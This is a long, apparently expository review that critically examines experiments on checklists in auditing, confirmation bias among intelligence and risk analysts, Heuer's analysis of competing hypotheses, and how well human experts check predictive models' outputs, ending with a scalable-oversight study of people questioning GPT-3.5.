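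The instruction removed most of the harm on factors that had changed. It also told auditors to do what the researchers were scoring, which may have made it look more useful than it would be in practice. But it barely affected how well auditors with blank forms spotted changes, so it seems to have weakened the influence of the old answers specifically. The statistical evidence that it helped auditors with old answers more than those with blank forms is marginal, though. In an earlier experiment that Bonner and Majors describe, general reminders to be sceptical did not help.

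Auditors may keep an old answer because it takes less effort or because they think their firm accepts it. Filled-in forms did the most harm among auditors who thought it was acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, which is consistent with the second explanation.

### A completed form and a different question

Completing a checklist can influence a person's judgment on a question the checklist doesn't cover. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013) showed this in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, a study of 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm. The auditors rated two accounting methods that made a company's profits look higher or lower without clearly breaking any rule. Half of them first completed a checklist of the facts the company had to disclose. The company had disclosed everything required, but that doesn't show that its accounting methods were acceptable.

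On an 11-point scale of acceptability, auditors who had completed the checklist gave the first method an average of 6.22 and the second 5.78. Those without it gave both methods an average of 4.21. Some checklist users wrongly marked a few facts as missing, but the number they marked was unrelated to their ratings, which suggests that completing the checklist mattered more than the answers on it.

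The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so there was no correct rating. The experiment shows that an irrelevant task made auditors more lenient, but not which group was closer to the truth. The effect was larger among auditors told that the company's managers had hired them than among those told that an independent committee had. A completed checklist may have given the auditors who thought managers had hired them an excuse for giving the answer their client wanted.

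### Stories instead of lists

Auditors can connect the separate signs of fraud on a checklist by forming a story that explains them. For example, managers who need to meet a profit target might record next year's sales early, so the money that customers supposedly owe keeps growing. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to link a company's red flags and unusual figures to its managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that auditors did better with open-ended questions that encouraged them to think of their own risk factors than with a checklist.

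A story can help with omission neglect because it can lead an auditor to facts that nobody put on a list. If managers recorded sales early, for example, the shipping documents should be dated later than the invoices. An auditor can check this even if no form mentions shipping documents.

But a story can also encourage pattern-seeking. If the story about the profit target has three links, and each is 60% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 22% likely (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Adding a detail can make the story more convincing even though it can't make it more probable. An inventive auditor could connect almost any three red flags into a story, including three that coincide by chance at an honest company.

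An experiment about a real fraud can't show how often people wrongly suspect honest companies. Researchers would also have to give people honest companies with a few red flags and count how many they suspect. Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, came closer by including a case with a low risk of fraud. He prompted some of his 85 accounting students to think like fraud specialists, who ask whether the recorded events really happened, while auditors look for documents that support the records. Chui concluded that thinking like a fraud specialist can improve fraud risk assessment. Starting with a question, as his students did, may be safer than starting with a story and defending it. Someone who does start with a story could also write an innocent one that explains the same signs, then look for facts that fit only one of them.

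### Where lists help

Checklists work better when the main risk is forgetting something. In research that van Rinsum and colleagues review, auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls found more weaknesses than auditors without one. Another checklist improved auditors' probability estimates by helping them recall what they already knew. In a third study, a checklist did not help auditors assess the probability of fraud, but a more advanced computer system did help them tell cases with fraud from cases without it.

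A checklist suits a search for weaknesses because every weakness found is useful, and an item that doesn't apply does little harm. Rating fraud risk is different because the auditor has to weigh the items that don't apply against those that do.

A list can also prompt people to look at evidence they would otherwise skip. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, report that practitioners and regulators worry that auditors who trust a company's managers pay too little attention to motives and opportunities for fraud. A form with separate questions about these would at least make auditors consider them. It could also include the less popular benchmarks that NC State reported to be better at identifying fraud. If auditors all answer the same questions, a supervisor can see where they disagree.

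### A prompt with a single cue

Even one well-chosen cue can change what experts find. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) tested 31 auditors, most of them current or retired partners or directors, with an average of 24 years' experience. Each studied excerpts from four conference calls in which chief executives answered financial analysts' questions. About half the excerpts came from companies whose results were later linked to fraud, and the auditors knew this. The researchers told half the auditors that a useful cue was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue.

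Without the prompt, auditors correctly identified 43% of the fraudulent companies and 83% of the others. With it, they identified 70% and 72%. Only the improvement on fraudulent companies was statistically significant, but with so few auditors, the decline on the others could still be real. Auditors who got the prompt were also better at marking the sentences that related to the fraud, so they weren't just more suspicious of everything.

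The possible decline matters because fraud is much rarer outside the experiment. Among 10,000 companies with a 1% fraud rate, these percentages imply that auditors with the prompt would catch 70 frauds instead of 43, but raise about 2,770 false alarms instead of 1,680. That is about 40 extra false alarms for each extra fraud caught. With or without the prompt, only about 2.5% of the companies they flagged would be fraudulent. The prompt would help by reducing the share of frauds among the companies they cleared from about 0.7% to 0.4%.

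The researchers also chose calls that favoured the prompt. They picked eight of the ten companies so that the fraudulent ones had more signs of dissonance in the executive's voice, and the other two went against that pattern. The experiment therefore shows that auditors can use a valid cue when someone points it out, but it doesn't show how valid this cue is in an ordinary set of calls.

### Designing a list and using it elsewhere

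The experiments suggest that people should write down their own concerns before they see the official list. People who see the list first may have trouble thinking of what it leaves out, and a blank line for "other" is unlikely to fix that. The form should also show how much a "no" counts, or at least warn that it may count for very little. Where conditions change often, leaving the answers blank is safer than filling in last year's, unless the firm makes clear that it wants people to look for changes. No study has tested all of these features together.

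Omission neglect probably isn't confined to auditing, since students and mechanics showed it with cars. If a child protection form has no question about a new adult in the home, the person using it may well give that factor too little weight.

A list may not reassure child protection workers as easily, because the effect depends on most of the boxes being empty. Families usually come to a child protection agency because somebody is already worried, so a worker may tick many boxes for families who will never harm a child. Someone who only counts ticks could then be too alarmed rather than too calm.

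Auditors also have reasons to avoid false alarms. Hobson and colleagues argue that they learn to explain away signs of fraud because investigating costs money and strains relations with the client. A prompt to look for warning signs may correct that habit. But a child protection worker who expects to be blamed if she misses a case and the child dies may already be inclined to suspicion, and the same kind of prompt could lead her to raise more false alarms without finding many more children in danger.

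## Experiments on confirmation bias in analysts and assessors

An expert can complete a well-designed checklist and still interpret each item in favour of what she already believes. In 1989, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tested for this bias in US Army intelligence analysts, in an experiment summarised by Cheikes and colleagues. Working in pairs, the analysts studied a battlefield, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and said how confident they were. They then received three batches of 15 reports each. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral, so the evidence never favoured either route over the other.

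The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised contrary reports as such, but gave them less weight than supporting ones, often treated them as neutral and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception. Two pairs of analysts who started with opposite views could both become more confident after reading the same 45 reports.

### Training national risk analysts

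Many governments ask experts to estimate how likely floods, pandemics, wars and other national disasters are. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 people who had contributed to such an assessment in an unnamed European country. They made up over half of the country's national risk analysts. The study also tested 118 master's students in risk-related programmes for comparison.

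The study gave the analysts and students a questionnaire, about 40 minutes of training, and a second questionnaire. The training was a short lecture on cognitive biases followed by a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Of the 71 analysts, 56 completed both questionnaires properly, as did 116 of the students. Several analysts missed one session because of work.

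The questions asked people how they would test a rule or a suspected cause. In an invented example, an analyst wants to test the rule that every district that flooded had a low dyke. She should check the flooded districts and those with high dykes, because a flooded district with a high dyke would disprove the rule. Checking districts with low dykes would not test the rule, since it allows them to flood or stay dry. The score was the share of answers that showed confirmation bias, from 0 to 1.

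The analysts showed less bias than the students, but still a considerable amount. Their average score was above 0.35 on every test, even after the training, and the students' was above 0.45. Both groups improved by similar amounts. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected the analysts to have an advantage only on questions about national risks, but the analysts did about as well on general questions.

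They take this as evidence that experience and expertise reduce bias, but the comparison can't establish that. The analysts were 43 years old on average and had worked for nearly 19 years, while the students were 23 and had worked for one. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for age, experience and education, but such an adjustment is weak when the groups overlap so little. The government had also chosen the analysts, perhaps partly because they already reasoned carefully.

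The evidence for the training is also incomplete, because no untrained group answered both questionnaires. People may have improved because they had just practised on similar questions, or because the lecture made it obvious which answers the researchers wanted. A difference in difficulty between the two versions of the questionnaire can't explain the improvement, because half of the participants got one version first and half got the other.

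People with the most biased scores at the start improved the most, as the researchers had predicted. Training that had no effect would produce the same pattern, because an unusually bad score is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Luck probably mattered a lot here, since people's scores on the general questions had a correlation of only 0.19 with their scores on the risk questions. The questionnaire is therefore better for comparing groups than for measuring one analyst's bias.

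Nobody knows whether the trained analysts went on to make better risk estimates. The experiment took place at a conference marking the end of the country's five-yearly assessment, after the estimates were complete.

The researchers also measured the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. Both groups showed it before and after the training, and it did not correlate with their confirmation bias scores. An agency therefore can't count on the analysts who most need training to ask for it.

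### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought analysts needed a procedure as well as a warning about bias. His method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, requires them to compare several explanations at once. American and British government handbooks for analysts include it.

Suppose a country's troops gather at a border. The analyst first lists the possible explanations: an attack, an exercise and a bluff to win concessions. She then lists the evidence and rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent). She rates each item against every explanation before going on to the next item.

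| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather at the border | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Field hospitals receive fresh blood | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Army calls up reservists | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Government announces a date for withdrawal | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Next, she removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations, such as the gathering of troops, which fits all three equally well. She then adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, that the troops are gathering for an exercise.

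Before reporting this, she checks whether her conclusion depends on one or two items. It depends on the withdrawal date. If the date is a lie and she deletes that row, the exercise explanation goes from the best score to the worst. Her report should give the relative likelihood of all three explanations. She also lists future signs that would support or contradict her conclusion, such as troops staying past the announced date.

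Heuer's total ignores positive ratings because most evidence fits several explanations, so an analyst can nearly always find plenty that supports her favourite. But evidence rarely rules an explanation out, and supporting evidence can be informative too. If she added up all the ratings in the last three rows, an attack would come first with +2, ahead of an exercise with +1 and a bluff with 0. By Bayes' rule, fresh blood should make her more worried about an attack if it is more common before attacks than before exercises, but Heuer's total doesn't count it in favour of an attack.

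The matrix also does not include the base rate. If this army held an exercise at the same border every spring and had last attacked 40 years ago, the ratings would be the same.

### Trials of the method

Cheikes, Lehner and their colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests and published it in a journal in 2008. Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They read 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the American battleship Iowa in 1989 and judged three possible causes: a crewman rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction set it off, or another crewman planted a device. After every 15 items, they divided 100 points among the causes to show how likely they thought each was.

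People tended to give more weight to new evidence when it supported a cause they already favoured. They mistook evidence against a cause for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without Heuer's method and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the method made no significant difference.

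This experiment is weak evidence in either direction. Only five experienced analysts used the method, and only five inexperienced people worked without it. The statistical tests counted each participant nine times, which makes the results look more certain than they are. People using the method also rated the evidence as they read, while the others rated it at the end.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them had half a day's training in the analysis of competing hypotheses and were told to use it, while the other half worked however they liked. All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such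 as which languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, assuming that the facts are independent within each tribe. Someone who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the base rates, which are set by the sizes of the tribes, would give Acanda and Conda about a third each, although Acanda is the least likely.

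Nine of the 25 analysts using the method chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 who answered without it. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Only three analysts using the method took the base rates into account, compared with 13 of those working without it.

The method did change how they worked. Twenty of the analysts using it considered how diagnostic the facts were, compared with eight of the others, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But only five followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

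The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, and these should have added up to 100%. The average total was 177% with the method and 154% without it. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the analysts who used the method as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Their probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others.

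The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The confidence interval ranges from a 2-point reduction in error with the method to an 11-point increase. A large benefit on this task is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove that the method does harm. Both groups did badly. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been wrong by only 13.5 points.

The task may have been too neat to test the method fully. It listed all the hypotheses, and nearly everyone in both groups wrote them down, so the trial couldn't show whether having to list alternatives helps an analyst who would otherwise overlook the right explanation. Dhami and colleagues argue that if the method doesn't help with a simple problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a murky one, but it might help there by prompting analysts to consider explanations they would have missed.

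Karvetski and Mandel tested the method with less clear evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases in which the evidence came from informants of varying reliability and used vague words such as "likely". The participants first said what probability each word and reliability grade meant to them, so the researchers could compare their conclusions with what their own figures implied. The conclusions of people using the method were no more coherent than those of people without it, and both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. Those using the method also tended to rate evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it supported both equally. However, the participants weren't intelligence analysts, and again they didn't have to come up with the hypotheses themselves.

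The method can also encourage double counting. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using the method rated two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them choose six questions to ask from a list of 24. Some students had learnt Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, and the rest had learnt about biases in general. Both groups mostly chose questions that could point to the suspect's innocence, and only about a third of those taught Heuer's method said they had used its matrix. Because the students showed little confirmation bias, the experiment couldn't show whether the method removes it.

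### Whether analysts have the bias

Dhami and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't show that analysts are generally prone to confirmation bias. Of the 20 untrained analysts in their trial who set out the evidence in a table or list, 16 combined the evidence for and against each tribe, and four counted only the evidence in favour.

A later test of 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets had a similar result. They chose between two hypotheses in problems where the choice depended on whether they counted only supporting evidence, only contrary evidence or both. Judging by their choices, 41 used both kinds of evidence, 12 used only supporting evidence and nine used only contrary evidence, which is the approach Heuer recommends. Almost all of those who used both changed their answer when a change in the credibility of the evidence called for it. Only three of the nine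 who used contrary evidence alone did so, but this group was small.

But these tests would catch only an extreme form of the bias. Tolcott's Army analysts would probably have passed, because they counted contrary reports but gave them too little weight. The Dutch analysts received matrices with the ratings already filled in, so they had no chance to misread an item. Nobody in the British trial had a reason to favour one tribe at the start, so participants had no prior belief for the evidence to confirm.

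The results therefore show that most analysts don't ignore contrary evidence, but they don't show that analysts weigh it fairly once they have a view. Heerma van Voss and colleagues instead measured how people choose a test. An analyst could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The other dispute is whether the method adds errors of its own. Karvetski and Mandel report that intelligence agencies have tended to assume that such techniques almost certainly do no harm. In the British trial, half of the untrained analysts used base rates but hardly any of the trained ones did, which is good evidence against that assumption. Some of these errors may be easy to fix. The procedure in a British defence handbook is to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. This keeps the supporting evidence but still leaves out the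 base rate.

The layout of a matrix may even affect which evidence people consider. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, most people who saw the hypotheses as columns, as in Heuer's matrix, gave the answer that comes from counting only supporting evidence, while most who saw them as rows gave the answer that takes contrary evidence into account.

### Showing the distracting details later

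Forensic psychologists often have to read a whole case file, including details irrelevant to the task. Some researchers recommend that a colleague release the file in stages, with the most relevant information first, so that the assessor doesn't form an early opinion from less relevant details.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, ran an experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment. The participants read about a fictional man in prison for rape and filled in part of an actuarial scale, using facts such as his age at release and his criminal record. The researchers then told them that the correct result was a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of a new violent or sexual offence within five years. Finally, the participants said whether their own assessment would be higher than the scale's, lower or the same.

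One group saw only the facts that the scale required. Before using the scale, a second group also read details chosen to make the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. A third group read those details after using the scale but before giving their own assessment.

| Distracting details | People | Departed from the scale's result | Filled in the scale wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
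| Never shown | 106 | 48% | 19% |
| Shown before the scale | 99 | 76% | 32% |
| Shown after the scale | 103 | 72% | 23% |

About 95% of the departures were upwards. The researchers report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. The results were about 21 times as probable if the details increased departures from the scale as they were if the details had no effect. They were about 7.5 times as probable if showing the details later made no difference as they were if it helped, but this figure fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded everyone who had filled in the scale wrongly. The evidence that the delay is useless is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the details matter.

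The delay may also have helped people score the scale, which was an earlier step. As the last column shows, people who saw the details first made more scoring mistakes. Oberlader and Verschuere didn't set out to test this, and a longer text may have made the relevant facts harder to find.

The delay had little effect on the final assessment, probably because people still had the details in mind when they made it. A stricter procedure would have them record a final assessment before seeing the rest of the file, and then explain any change. Even in the group who never saw the details, nearly half rated the man as riskier than the scale did, and some said they expected sex offenders to reoffend more often than its figures suggested.

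The man was fictional, so no outcome could show who was right. The experiment measures how far people moved away from the scale, but moving away is an error only if the details don't help to predict reoffending. Trained psychologists may also trust a scale more than people do when they have just learnt about it from a 90-second video.

### A flaw that everyone noticed

*On the interplay of data and cognitive bias in crisis information management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the problem was in the data. The researchers recruited 24 people, 21 of them experienced in crisis response, and divided them into three groups, each responsible for one country in a fictional epidemic. The analysts in each group had two and a half hours to produce maps and tables. Decision-makers then joined them and had an hour to decide where to put treatment centres.

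The researchers had split the figures for each country's worst-hit district among the analysts' files. In one country, that district had 310 cases over four months, but one analyst's file showed only the five from the first month, which made it look like the least affected district. Another had only the 20 from the second month, and so on. The group only had to combine their files to get the right total.

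All three groups noticed that their files differed, and one group warned the others, but none combined the figures successfully. In some cases, one person put an incomplete file in a shared folder and everyone else worked from it. As the deadline approached, the analysts concentrated on producing something they could present. They told the decision-makers that the data had problems, but the decision-makers didn't insist on a correction, and one remarked that "indecision kills". No group noticed that only one member had figures for hospital beds, which was a second flaw in the data.

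The participants could then request more datasets, choosing from ten short descriptions. Five descriptions supported the group's choice of priority district and five opposed it. The 17 people in the analysis requested an average of 2.9 supporting datasets and 1.8 opposing ones, a statistically significant difference.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias reinforces decisions based on flawed data. The experiment supports only part of this. Participants never received the datasets they asked for or made another decision, so it can't show that the original mistake would have persisted. The researchers' explanation, time pressure, is plausible but untested, because no group had complete data or more time. The participants' failure to combine the files is the more useful finding, because they didn't have to misread anything and carried on even though they knew about the flaw.

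### Remedies that changed judgements

The best evidence that training can improve real forecasts comes from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people predicted world events over four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability judgement improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the study of national risk analysts, this test had a control group and compared judgements with real outcomes. However, better scores don't show that confirmation bias decreased, because forecasters can improve in other ways, such as by using base rates.

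Withholding the distracting details also brought people's judgements closer to the actuarial scale. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. People given this instruction were less inclined to discount evidence against their own view.

Adjusting the British analysts' answers arithmetically made them more accurate without changing how the analysts reasoned. Replacing each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging works only if several people have answered the same question, and it can't add a hypothesis that all of them missed.

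The national risk analysts' training has so far changed only their test scores. A training game that Dhami and colleagues mention has also changed only test scores, though its effect on confirmation bias lasted at least two months.

Showing the details later didn't noticeably improve people's assessments, and no one who noticed the flaw in the epidemic data corrected it. Heuer's method made analysts more thorough in some ways but didn't make them right more often. An agency that wants to keep the method could add a line for the base rate and count supporting evidence too, but none of these trials tested that version.

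## Experiments on people checking a predictive model

Organisations that use a predictive model often have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. The checker is supposed to catch the model's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone, but can fail at either. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little regard for contrary evidence. Undue distrust, which many researchers call algorithm aversion, is giving the output less weight than it deserves. Selective adherence is following a model's advice when it matches what one already believes and discounting it otherwise, so the same person can trust the model too much in one case and too little in another.

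*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on AI when it is correct and disregarding it when it is incorrect. Nobody can do this consistently, because people checking a model don't know which of its outputs are correct. If the model is right nine times out of ten and they have no other information, they should follow it every time, and they will be wrong in a tenth of cases. Following wrong advice is therefore a sign of bias only if they had good enough reason to reject it.

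### Why the first answer has to be on record

Suppose an auditor reports an honest company as a likely fraud after seeing a model's output. She could have got there in three ways:

| Her view before the advice | Model's output | Her final view | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Fraud | Fraud | Wrong advice overturned a right answer |
| Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | She was already wrong, and the advice supported her |
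| Fraud | Honest | Fraud | She rejected right advice |

The first row may show automation bias, and the third may show undue distrust. Without a record of the auditor's initial judgment, a researcher can't tell the first row from the second, and counting both as automation bias would blame the model for mistakes the auditor had already made. An auditor whose cases repeatedly fall in the second and third rows may be showing selective adherence, which means accepting advice that agrees with her own view and rejecting advice that doesn't.

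A comparison group that works without the model can show how many extra errors wrong advice causes on average, but not which people changed their minds.

Recording their first view may make people reluctant to change it. The timing of advice also matters. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared showing advice during the task with showing it at another time, and concluded that the best timing depends on the use.

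### Cadets and an unreliable algorithm

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, recorded first answers from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person had a few seconds per aircraft to judge from wing and tail shapes whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

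On the easier trials, people could check the advice against a guide. When the algorithm was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to be lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right.

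The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment included practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took the test in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

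The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so they seem to have been responding to advice in general. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the public did so at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

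Kahn and colleagues report much more undue distrust than automation bias. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1% of theirs. The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The figures don't support this well, because of how the researchers appear to have counted.

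The researchers describe the analysis as covering trials where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But it includes 516 trials by cadets, about as many as all the easier trials with an algorithm's advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% ≈ 520). They also defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got advice that agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. About half of the advice was right, so rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of all trials would mean rejecting it in nearly 90% of the trials where it was given. That is hard to believe of cadets who had got most of the practice rounds right unaided, unless most of these "rejections" were agreements. A better measure would include only trials where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the researchers have the data to calculate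 it.

### Pathologists and a second opinion from AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. All but three were pathologists, and most of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They first made their estimates unaided, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI model's predictions. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

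The experts' average error was lower with the AI, falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But everyone did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images again.

The researchers measured automation bias by checking whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side after seeing a correct prediction. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the difference of nine cases could easily be due to chance.

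An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, in other medical fields. The 7% understates the chance that a pathologist will follow wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include many where this error was impossible: the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong.

The two-week gap should have made people less likely to stick to their first estimate just to be consistent. But experts who estimate by eye again after that long will not give exactly the same answer, so some would have crossed the 25% line even without the AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 38 errors the AI caused.

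These errors occurred equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. The experts' average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to say much about severity.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, in which a number that someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

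weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI predicts 40% and she settles on 30%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final answer. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. They interpret this as moderate anchoring that gets stronger under time pressure.

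The same weights could appear even if the experts had ignored the AI, because both of their estimates and the AI's prediction depend partly on the true percentage of tumour cells. If the AI is about as accurate as an expert's first estimate, both will help to predict her second estimate about equally well. A countdown makes the first estimate less accurate, which would reduce its weight and increase the AI's. The experts probably did use the predictions, but only a comparison with second estimates made without seeing the AI's prediction could show how much.

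Moving halfway towards advice isn't necessarily a mistake either, because an expert with two independent and equally good estimates should average them. More worryingly, the AI's advice still seemed to influence experts when it was poor, though less strongly.

More experienced staff seemed to rely on the AI less. People who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, but it is unclear which caused which. For example, relying on the AI may have made them more confident because they no longer had to decide alone.

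### Advice that agrees with the checker

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system that assessed patients and sorted them by the care they needed. Participants trusted and accepted recommendations more when the recommendations matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnoses.

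In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers similarly followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these fitted their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

An unbiased checker would also trust agreeing advice more. Suppose a psychologist is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. Bayes' rule gives the following odds:

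odds that both are right when they agree = (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2) ≈ 9.3

odds that the model is right when they disagree = (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.7

The model's answer is therefore about 90% likely to be right when the two agree and 63% likely when they disagree. The psychologist should trust the model less when it contradicts her, but she should still follow it. If she keeps her own diagnosis whenever they disagree, she is showing selective adherence and will be less accurate. Keeping her diagnosis would be right if she were more accurate than the model.

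People's preference for advice that agrees with them doesn't show which of these possibilities is true, and a mock AI has no real record of accuracy to compare with the expert's. The participants' greater scepticism is justified if those who claim more expertise are more accurate, but claimed expertise can be a poor guide to accuracy, as the physicians with the heart catheters showed.

The psychologist's calculation also assumes that the model's errors are independent of hers. If the model learned from diagnoses by psychologists with the same training, it may share their mistakes, and its agreement with her is then weaker evidence than it seems. If it always repeats her errors, its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

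Someone who follows a model only when it agrees with her always keeps her first answer. She is as accurate as she was without the model, and probably more confident. This habit protects her from a faulty model, but as *‘Just like I thought’* points out, it also makes a fair model less likely to correct human bias.

Other researchers have tested for selective adherence based on stereotypes rather than people's own diagnoses. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the source was an algorithm or an expert. Because the researchers varied the teacher's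 background, they could detect this pattern without recording participants' initial judgments.

A repeat with Dutch civil servants did not find the pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

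A checker who doesn't know the answer can question the model or look for evidence elsewhere. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, and they knew that the model was usually but not always right.

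In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After giving a first answer, they discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that, for each person, the model's own answer was right on three and wrong on one. Half the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer.

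Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, without a matching loss on the questions it got right.

That benefit came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. The arguments may have made people more hesitant rather than better at spotting errors. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general and had worse Brier scores (0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others).

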